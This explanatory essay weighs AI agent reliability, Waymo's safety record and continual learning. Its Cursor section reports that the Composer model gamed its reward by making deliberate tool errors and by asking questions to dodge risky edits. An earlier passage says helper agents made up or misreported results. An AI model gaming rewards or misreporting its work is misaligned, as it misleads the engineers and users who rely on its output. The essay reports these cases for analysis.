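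*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability separately from accuracy. It tests 15 models for whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes, can tell when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious damage when it does. This work was the basis for Narayanan's report in July that reliability had risen far less than accuracy.

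One of their twelve measures is the consistency of outcomes. They run a task several times and score it (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. An agent that always completes one half of its tasks and never the other therefore scores 1, while an equally accurate agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. The first agent is much easier to work with, because its user can learn which tasks to give it.

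However, the formula also penalises some kinds of progress. If an old model always failed at a task and a new one succeeds 70% of the time, the outcome consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0.16. Outcome consistency is only a ninth of the overall reliability score, so this can't explain all of the lag. But a model can become much more useful while its overall reliability score barely changes.

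Cotra doubts that reliability is a separate quality that developers must improve gradually. She thinks agents lack one or two specific abilities, above all noticing and correcting their own mistakes, and that reliability could follow quickly once those abilities reach human level. Narayanan agreed that the reliability gap might not take long to close, though he expects it will. The behavior of the CRUX agents doesn't clearly support either view. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. But when their own reviewers kept rejecting an approach, the main agents never abandoned it.

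### Narayanan's personal-assistant test

Cotra asked what Narayanan would think if, in 2025 or 2026, a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He replied, "That would definitely be a big shift." He listed several obstacles, including unreliability, cost, a poor grasp of context, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack an agent. If developers overcame all of them within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how it happened so fast.

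Two products of this kind appeared in September 2026. Meta's Muse manages its user's tasks in the background around the clock. OpenAI says its Dots can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*).

Some independent reviewers were won over. Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, had been slow to warm to AI but called Muse "actually pretty good" and recommended it to beginners. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, was using his agent more and more within days of setting it up. Other accounts were less favorable. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026) reports that Dots stumbled in a live demonstration. The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) describes a writer who trusted Muse with email, credit cards, health data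 and the children's schedules, with mixed success. Grush (2026), in *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse*, won't use it at all because an agent with more freedom has more chances to make mistakes and create security problems, which is a reasonable worry but not evidence that Muse has failed.

Reviews like these are weak evidence of reliability, even when favourable. If an agent successfully completed all 30 errands a reviewer gave it, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Even at a failure rate of 1%, an agent that ran ten errands a day would get about three wrong every month.

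Taken literally, Cotra's test has been at least partly met, because general assistants arrived on time and some people who tried them wanted to keep using them. Narayanan's own conditions were stricter, and a few good weeks with an agent can't show that Meta or OpenAI has solved prompt injection or made its agent dependable. His later statements don't suggest that he has changed his mind, but they don't settle the matter. He made his July remarks on reliability before either product came out, and in November he used "growing chasm" to refer to open-ended tasks in general.

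Cotra had asked how quickly AI would affect the real world, so a clear pass would count mainly against the impact claim. How the companies trained their agents matters more for the capability claim. If Muse or Dots learned its skills mostly on simulated websites, those skills would be close to the lab-made ability that Narayanan said would convince him. OpenAI bought hundreds of simulated websites for an earlier agent. But if the agents improved mainly because millions of people had used earlier versions and exposed their mistakes, they would be an example of Narayanan's feedback loop, though it would be running much faster than he expected.

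## Self-driving cars as a test case

Driving is the main example in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay of a skill that AI developers could not build quickly in a lab. Self-driving cars have to cope with real traffic, where a mistake can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the cars developed in many ways as AlphaZero did. Better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. But AlphaZero took hours and the cars took more than two decades, because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of driving. A company that has tested ten cars with employees ready to take over can't responsibly go straight to ten thousand cars with no one inside.

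### The two decades

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and none of them got as far as eight miles. Five finished a similar course the next year. Google started its own project in 2009 and later turned it into a company, Waymo. By 2015 its test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, almost always with a trained driver at the wheel. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund.)

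Caution kept the early rounds small, but later rounds grew quickly. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026 the total had passed 270 million, doubling about every five months on average. At its 2026 pace of more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo takes less than three days to cover the distance that Google's self-driving project drove in its first six years.

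The comparison with AlphaZero is also a little unfair, because it sets one training run against the entire history of a field. People wrote chess programs for about four decades before one beat the world champion in 1997, and AlphaZero came twenty years after that. Engineers working on self-driving cars in 2004 had no neural networks that could reliably recognise a cyclist in a photograph. They spent part of the next two decades waiting for better AI methods, which more driving in 2005 would not have produced.

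### The teenage driver

Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. If the world limits how fast driving can be learned, the limit must allow at least that pace. He suspects that AI takes longer because it learns less from the same amount of data, and he expects this to improve as AI gets more computing power and better algorithms and contributes more to its own development.

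A learner who drives for twenty hours at 25 miles an hour covers 500 miles. Google's cars had driven 2,600 times as far by 2015 and still needed someone at the wheel, so the gap Alexander describes is real. But a sixteen-year-old has spent her life learning how objects move and what people tend to do, including thousands of hours watching traffic from the passenger seat. She already knows that a child may run after a ball that rolls into the road. Some of her advantage may be innate, since evolution shaped human vision. The twenty hours mostly teach her to handle the vehicle and apply the rules.

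This makes the teenager a poor measure of how little data driving requires, but it doesn't defeat Alexander's argument. An AI might also learn most of what it needs to know about balls and children from video or other tasks before it drives. It would only have to learn this once, because a company can copy the result into every car, while each teenager has to learn it separately.

The teenager also isn't a very safe driver. In the United States, drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Parents and legislators tolerate this because teenagers have to learn somehow and most improve. They are much less tolerant of self-driving car companies. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave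 up on the robotaxi business the following year.

So Alexander is comparing the time it takes a person to become a passable driver with the time it took companies to build cars that drive much better than that. Greater data efficiency would shorten both, but it would do little to help anyone tell whether a car is safe.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

A driving examiner can pass a teenager in under an hour because people have long experience of how other people drive. A teenager who stops for one pedestrian will probably stop for the next, even one who is dressed unusually. Nobody can assume this of a new kind of software, so a company has to demonstrate it differently, and the obvious way is to drive a lot and count the crashes.

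Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, worked out in 2016 how much driving that would take. Suppose a car has a probability *F* of a fatal failure in any given mile. Its probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *F*, a company needs a run so long that a car with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

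*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*)

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* uses the American fatality rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That gives *F* = 0.0000000109 deaths per mile and *n* = 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, so a run without any is unlikely to be luck. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

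Even then, the company would have shown only that its cars were no worse than human drivers. Stronger claims would take much longer to prove. Claims about injuries or crashes would take much less driving to prove, because injuries and crashes are more common than deaths.

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than human, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
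| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than human | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

(The last row also assumes that the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference.)

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release, at least as far as deaths are concerned. They recommended simulation, limited pilot services and rules that change as evidence comes in. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) said that releasing the cars early might make them improve faster and save more lives overall, but that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

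This problem would remain even if Alexander were completely right about data efficiency, because a car that learned to drive in twenty hours would still need to drive 275 million miles to demonstrate its safety.

But the obstacle shrinks as the fleet grows. At more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo drives 275 million miles in about sixteen months, and its total must have passed that figure in July 2026. That doesn't complete the proof, because the figure assumes no deaths. At least two people died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in 2025, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. In each case another vehicle hit the Waymo car, but the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include these too. The same method requires about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. Waymo would reach the larger figure around the end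 of 2027 if nobody else died.

The required distance also depends on the benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At its 2022 figure of 1.34, a run without deaths would have to last only 224 million miles. However, the national rate includes fast rural roads where Waymo doesn't operate. A benchmark for city streets alone could be lower, which would lengthen the run again.

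A more basic difficulty is that the car keeps changing. Lorenzo Strigini, a software-reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones 2025), defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that the inference assumes the same system used in the same way. Since its first million miles, Waymo has updated its software, introduced new vehicles and entered new cities. Strictly, each change restarts the count of miles. In practice, a good record with the last version is some evidence about the next one, but a regulator can't use the formula to work out how much.

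### Waymo's crash record

There is now plenty of evidence on injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo that compared the company's crash rates with human benchmarks. They first covered 7.1 million driverless miles, then extended the comparison to 56.7 million in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The biggest reduction in the larger study was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Another group used liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

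IIHS did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside entering a car park, while people fail to report about half of their crashes. The researchers therefore read the reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places and years had 4.06 per million miles, according to Smart Cities Dive, which would be about 200 over the same distance.

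| Data | Driverless miles | Reduction in crashes or damage claims | Reduction in injury crashes or claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, first study | 7.1 million | 55% | 80% |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% | 92% |
| IIHS | 50 million | 68% | 81% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 270 million | – | 82% |

These four studies cover many of the same miles, so they aren't independent confirmations. But IIHS doesn't work for Waymo, and its result for injuries almost exactly matches the company's own. *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study, also reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

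Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), so the evidence above is limited to those roads. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports data from the California regulator for the third quarter of 2026, when remote staff assisted the cars 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or about once every 206 miles. Waymo can therefore run a safe service with software that still gets stuck fairly often, as long as the car can stop and wait for help.

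In Second Thoughts, Steve Newman wrote that in 2025, after twenty years of development, Waymo's cars still couldn't take passengers on freeways or in snow. Waymo has since begun freeway rides, but it halted them for more than two months in 2026 and resumed them at the end of July. In Dallas, it still had to test its cars on freeways without a driver before offering passengers freeway rides there. Waymo opened in Denver, where snow is common, in September 2026 and now faces its first winter there.

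### Tesla and China

Waymo's is the only American record that outsiders can judge in this way, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS. Tesla's customers supervise software that steers and brakes for them, and by the end of 2025 they had driven several billion miles with it, compared with 170.7 million driverless miles for Waymo. If widespread use were the main source of driving skill, Tesla should have been the first to offer driverless rides. Yet it began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, five years after Waymo opened in Phoenix, and an employee sat in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. Tesla began to offer some rides without the monitor in early 2026.

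Tesla and Waymo differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be a clean experiment. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar, lidar (which measures distances with lasers) and detailed maps. Still, the comparison is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the capability claim, in which the most widely adopted system improves fastest. A supervising driver also takes over just before the mistakes that would be most useful for training, so the company has to work out what would have happened.

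Chinese companies reached the same stage at about the same time. Baidu began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, and in October 2025 it reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week. China has different regulators and roads, and several of its cities were eager to have robotaxis. If American caution had been the main obstacle, China would probably have got there years earlier.

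### Simulation and new cities

Self-driving car companies have long done most of their test driving in simulation. By 2021, Waymo's software had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and about 20 billion in simulation. Engineers can recreate a real near miss and make the other car a little faster or the pedestrian a little closer, which would be too dangerous to try on a street.

Self-play also works for at least part of driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving system in simulated traffic with copies of itself. It covered about a billion miles without any recordings of human drivers, then beat the best specialised systems on three standard tests. This is close to what AlphaZero did, and it counts against the essay's assumption that driving can't easily be simulated. However, the tests were also simulations,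 and the simulator gave the system the other vehicles' positions, which a real car has to work out from its sensors, even in rain and glare.

Newer simulators can generate realistic sensor data. In February 2026 Waymo introduced a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will look as a car moves through it. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose system from Google DeepMind, and uses it to produce camera and lidar data for events its cars have rarely encountered, such as a tornado. Much of what Genie 3 has learned about the world comes from ordinary video, so the model gives Waymo's software something like the general knowledge a teenager has before learning to drive. Researchers at Waymo had already tried a more direct approach in 2024 with EMMA, a version of Google's Gemini model that plans a car's path from camera images. EMMA did well on standard tests, but it could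 handle only a few images at a time, used no lidar or radar and took a lot of computing power to run.

Simulation has not replaced driving on real roads. A company that trains on simulated tornadoes needs real footage or good physics to be confident that the simulation is accurate. Waymo still drives in each new city with a specialist in the car before letting the car drive alone. Its preparations for Tokyo in 2025 started with people driving the cars manually to collect data. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explores how to avoid the need for such data, which shows that collecting it is still a significant burden.

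But Waymo now needs much less time in each new place. It took two years to expand from Phoenix to San Francisco. On 8 July 2026, Waymo said it would soon remove the specialists from its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with only employees as passengers at first. Eight weeks later it was carrying some members of the public in three of those cities, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). From 14 October, anyone in San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). The fourteen weeks between the July announcement and that date do not include the earlier mapping and supervised driving. Later in October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

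Cities differ in their junctions, weather and driving habits, but most of what Waymo's software learned in Phoenix evidently helps in Tampa. This bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI may have to learn complex work separately in each organisation. If organisations are like cities in this respect, AI will take years to learn the work in the first few, then learn it much faster in the next hundred.

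### What held the cars back

Before 2020, the main limit was capability. Arizona's governor ordered state agencies to support self-driving tests in 2015, so Waymo had the state's support for five years before it opened to the public there. Slow adoption by passengers wasn't the limit either, because there was no driverless service for them to use. The cars weren't good enough, partly because AI methods were immature and partly because learning on real roads was slow and dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the difficulty of learning on real roads held the cars back, though, as Alexander says, a system that needed less data would have been held back less.

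From 2020 onwards, the need to prove safety and get permission held Waymo back more than capability did. Its cars could drive around Phoenix by themselves, but it took tens of millions of miles to build a convincing record on injuries, and the record on deaths is still incomplete. Waymo also needed approval to expand, and California's regulator did not let it extend its service across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego until August 2026. These requirements mostly limit use. They also slow learning, because some dangers are so rare that only a large fleet will encounter them, but the cars were already crashing much less than people do before they had that experience. On freeways and in snow, capability was still a limit well after 2020.

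Slow adoption by customers explains very little of the delay in either period. The early test miles came from employees, and even now Waymo doesn't need passengers to gather experience. Hubbard found that in the third quarter of 2026 its mileage in California rose by 18% while its rides fell by 3%, and nearly half of the miles had no passenger. The case is therefore good evidence that AI must learn some skills in the real world, but poor evidence that it can learn them only as fast as institutions adopt it. Slow adoption would hold back an AI lawyer more, because it can't practise on a real case without a client, whereas a car can practise on a public road with nobody in it.

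## Learning on the job after deployment

When a Waymo car meets something odd in Phoenix, engineers have to train new software and send it to the fleet before the car can learn from it. Language models work in much the same way. A developer stops adjusting a model's parameters, also called weights, before releasing it, and no conversation changes them after that. A lawyer who loses a case may handle the next one differently, but the model she used will start the next case with the same weights.

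Continual learning is the lasting improvement of a deployed system from its own experience of use. If AI systems learned this way, slow adoption could limit how fast their capabilities grow, because some of their skills would come from being used.

### What counts as continual learning

Suppose an AI bookkeeper discovers that one supplier always puts the wrong tax rate on its invoices. It can handle those invoices correctly for the rest of the session because the correction is in its context window, the text a model can take into account at once. The correction is lost when the session ends unless it is stored somewhere. The bookkeeper could write a note in a file that its software loads at the start of every session. Or the software could search the firm's stored emails and invoices and put the relevant ones into the context window, which is called retrieval. Retrieval works if somebody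 wrote the problem down and the search finds it.

None of these changes the model's weights, but periodic retraining does. The developer collects conversations from many customers and trains the next model on them. However, that model may be months away, and a fact about one supplier would probably get lost among millions of others.

Researchers usually reserve "continual learning" for a system whose weights keep changing as it gains experience, without losing what it already knew. In practice the boundaries are blurry. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on how AI could keep learning without weight updates, points out that a developer who retrained a model every hour would have something very close to continual learning. And if an AI bookkeeper got steadily better at its job by keeping good notes, its employer wouldn't care whether the improvement was stored in the notes or the weights.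 Much of the argument about continual learning is over whether notes can ever produce that kind of steady improvement.

### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, June 2025), he rated them five out of ten at this work and complained that they did not improve. His human editors had become very good because they noticed small details, thought about what the audience liked and adjusted.

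He compared relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student a note about what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. He guessed that if AI progress stopped then, fewer than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also listed the lack of continual learning among the reasons agents couldn't yet work like employees, in remarks quoted by Willison.

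Patel agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI hasn't yet transformed most work, but he attributes this to the models' limitations. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called the slow-diffusion explanation "cope" for missing capabilities. He argues that companies hire people all the time, although hiring is risky and newcomers take months to become useful. In his view, an AI that could do the work would be easier to take on because it could read a firm's entire message history in minutes.

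Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Any programmer can set up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but large companies adopt it many months after start-ups do because lawyers and security staff have to approve it first. This is good evidence of a delay unrelated to the model's capabilities. Patel's comparison with hiring is also weaker in medicine and law, where even experienced people often have to requalify when they move abroad. Still, if Patel is right about most office work, a better model could remove much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to institutions.

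### Knowledge that stays inside one workplace

Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argued that the training would suit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, that the biologist would have a different small problem the next week, and that nobody will pay for a training pipeline for each problem.

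Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI may have to learn firm by firm because some of the knowledge it needs is unwritten. Labs can't pay experts to build training tasks for every employer's quirks, and some quirks change before anyone could finish building the tasks.

The data that would teach these things are also the hardest to share. A law firm's most instructive sessions concern its clients' secrets. A company that lets a shared model learn how it prices its bids may also be training its competitors' assistant. Emails contain the words of people who never agreed to let a model learn from them. In August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel predicted that labs would subsidise customers who let models learn from their work and perhaps refuse their best models to those who don't. Such terms might persuade a software company, but a hospital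 may not be free to accept them, whatever the discount.

### Could notes and a longer memory be enough?

Amodei thinks models might be able to learn enough about a job from long context windows. He said a model can learn within one session from a million tokens, which would take a person days or weeks to read. For example, a new programmer needs six months to understand a company's code, while Claude can read it. He said users of Claude Code seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year. He also saw a good chance that labs would solve continual learning itself within a year or two, but he thought AI could bring in trillions of dollars without it.

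Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code records most of what a newcomer needs to know. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thought Patel had given up on his tools too early. Patel could, for instance, have supplied a collection of edited passages at the start of each session so that the model didn't have to relearn his taste. Mowshowitz also pointed out that employers invest heavily in people, some of whom take years to produce more than they cost.

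*Prosaic Continual Learning* estimates how long a model could keep adding notes to its context window before running out of room. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the model needs half of it for the task at hand. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the notes will fill the other half in 50 days. By then, a new version with a larger window might have arrived and compressed the old notes. The model can also keep longer documentation on disk and read it when needed. If it wrote only 1,000 tokens of notes a day, the space would last 500 days.

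Keeping the whole experience instead of notes takes a lot of memory. Patel noted in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, stores about 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token it reads. A million tokens take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model itself. If a week of work came to a million tokens, six months would need over eight terabytes for a single worker. Newer designs store much less, and Patel doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle. But models also tend to get worse at using their context when it becomes very long.

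Notes seem good enough for teaching an AI the supplier's tax rate, and most other facts and rules that a worker could explain to a colleague. They are less promising for teaching it a film editor's sense of when a scene drags. Most office jobs need both kinds of knowledge, so notes may let an AI learn a good part of a job, and more of it in accounting than in editing.

### Obstacles to changing the weights

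A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, so training it on something new can overwrite something old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It first appeared in tiny networks over 35 years ago and still affects large language models, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the AI newsletter Transformer. To reduce forgetting, developers can mix old examples in with the new ones, or leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones, known as a low-rank adapter. Training an adapter needs little computing power but works poorly for large changes in skill.

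The other difficulty is that feedback is often missing or late. In work such as fighting a court case or building a business, the result may not be known for months or years, and nobody can rerun the events a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. Patel argues that AI therefore needs to learn from small amounts of messy experience. Data efficiency, which Alexander considered decisive for driving, matters here too, because one employee's week produces very little training data.

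### Methods in use or under test

Memory files are the simplest method, and ChatGPT and Claude already keep them. The hard part is deciding what to write, because the model has to work out what it knows now that a fresh copy wouldn't. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to do this. A model would finish a task and write notes, a fresh copy would attempt similar and dissimilar tasks with those notes, and the first model's reward would depend on how well both models did, minus a penalty for length. Its author believed memory was improving quickly but hadn't tested the proposal.

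Test-time training changes the weights while the model is in use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) trains the model to predict the next word in whatever the user has just given it to read, which is how language models learn in the first place. It also rehearses such updates during the model's original training, so that the model starts from weights that are easy to improve. Google's Nested Learning has a similar aim. Some of its layers change quickly to take in new information, while others change slowly and preserve old knowledge. Its test model beat standard ones on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that it probably just forgets a little less. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) warns that writing a particular document into a model's weights often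 makes the model worse at following instructions in general.

Self-distillation has the best published results of the four. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both teacher and student:

1. The teacher sees a question together with an expert's answer to it. The student sees only the question.
2. The student writes its own answer.
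3. At each word, the program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next word.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

The gap between the student and the teacher is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over possible words of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the student's probability for a word and *Q* is the teacher's. Suppose the next word must be "approve" or "query". The student gives them 90% and 10%, while the teacher, given the expert's answer, gives them 40% and 60%. The gap is 0.55. If training moves the student to 50% and 50%, the gap falls to 0.02. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with *P* and *Q* swapped. Because the student trains on answers it wrote itself, its weights change less than they would if it copied the expert word for word, so it forgets less.

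In one experiment, researchers taught a 7-billion-parameter model about natural disasters that had happened after its training data ended. They then asked it direct questions, and indirect ones such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

| How the model got the new facts | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
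| Training to copy answers about them | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, right article in the context window | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation clearly beat the other training methods, but a model given the right article in its context did slightly better still. This favours Amodei's side of the argument, at least for facts and when the search always finds the right article.

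Skills are a better test of Patel's concern. On medical questions, self-distillation raised another model's accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, while ordinary training on the same answers lowered it to 23.5%. With self-distillation, a single model learned science questions, tool use and medicine one after another and kept the earlier skills. With ordinary training, it began losing each skill as soon as training on the next one started. On the science questions, self-distillation's advantage over ordinary training grew from four points at 7 billion parameters to seven at 14 billion, though a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation.

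The method takes about two and a half times as much computation as ordinary training, and some forgetting remains. The test also covered only three skills, far fewer than a worker learns over a career. *iSDFT* (2026) cites later experiments by Wang and colleagues in which forgetting increased when models kept training in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which a model trained on a programming task balanced learning and forgetting better than with DeepSeek's group method.

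Most importantly, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on experts' answers, which a deployed assistant rarely gets. They leave learning from users' conversations to future work. Patel suggests using the model at the end of a long, successful session, when it has picked up what the job requires, to teach the model as it was before the session. That would need no expert, but it could pass on only what the model had learned during the session.

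### Learning from live users

Cursor already trains its coding models on what its customers do. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and no suggestion scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by making suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Each round of releasing a model and collecting data took up to two hours.

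The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is a modest skill, though one programmers will appreciate.

By March 2026, Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, and could release an improved version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a test with live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%.

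Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward system. Cursor had been discarding attempts in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such errors when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The engineers caught both problems and changed the rewards. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a related problem with the company's own assistant, where aiming for the highest acceptance rate could favour lots of short, simple suggestions.

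Continual learning already exists in a narrow form. It works at Cursor because millions of people give quick feedback on very similar tasks, and everyone gets the same updated model. Patel said in June that he had yet to see a product learn different things for different users in this way. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations. It also expects feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer jobs, although a user's verdict on a finished job should be more informative than a reaction to one edit.

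### One worker and 100,000 copies

Patel is extremely optimistic about AI that can learn on the job, though pessimistic about AI without that ability. Copies of such a model could do different jobs across the economy, and what they learned could be combined in one set of weights. He calls the possible result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could happen without further progress in algorithms.

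A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. If 100,000 copies of an AI model worked the same hours, they would together gain 100,000 years of experience in one year, or 2,500 forty-year careers. If they worked around the clock, they would together gain a human working year of experience every 72 seconds. 100,000 jobs is less than a tenth of one percent of American employment, so this wouldn't require most institutions to adopt AI.

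The total overstates what they would learn, because much of their experience would be repetitive. Patel suggested in his December essay, as quoted in a discussion on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, that the first thousand agents in a job would learn a great deal and the millionth very little, perhaps following a power law. Suppose the number of mistakes is proportional to experience raised to the power −0.2. Then 100,000 times as much experience would leave a tenth of the mistakes, while one person's forty-year career would leave about half. The exponent is invented, but under any such law the copies would end up far better than the person, though nowhere near 100,000 times better. They would gain most from rare events. A problem that one worker would meet once in a thousand years would occur about a hundred times a year among the copies.

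The copies can pool a lot of general experience even if most of what they learn is local. If they work for 1,000 firms, 100 at each, and nine tenths of what they learn is useful or shareable only inside the firm, the remaining tenth still adds up to 10,000 years of general experience a year. Each firm's copies would together gain another 90 years of local experience, while a small business with one copy would gain less than a year of it.

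Keeping separate weights for each firm costs money, though. Patel estimates that a large model such as DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when producing more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A firm with 100 copies would fall far short of that, and a single user might pay over a hundred times as much per word. Small adapters could avoid most of the cost if they can hold enough of what the copies learn. Combining separately trained weights into one good model is another unsolved problem, though Patel expects researchers to solve it eventually. If one customer taught a copy something false or malicious, pooling might also pass it to every other customer in the next update.

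More copies don't make slow feedback arrive sooner. If 100,000 copies each advise on a lawsuit that takes three years, their employers will have a great deal of evidence after three years and almost none before, whereas in programming the feedback comes within the hour. Pooled learning would therefore widen the existing gap between work that gives quick feedback and work that doesn't, unless copies could learn from early signs that a case was going badly.

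### Whose side does this help?

If models learn mainly from use, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability depends on deployment. Patel draws the same conclusion. He notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it publicly only in June. If use were the main source of improvement, the company would have missed a lot of learning in those four months, and a rival with a slightly worse model could have caught up by releasing sooner. The lab with the most users would also improve fastest. In December, Patel expected competitors to copy any breakthrough quickly enough to keep any lab from getting far ahead. By August, he gave more weight to the leader's advantage.

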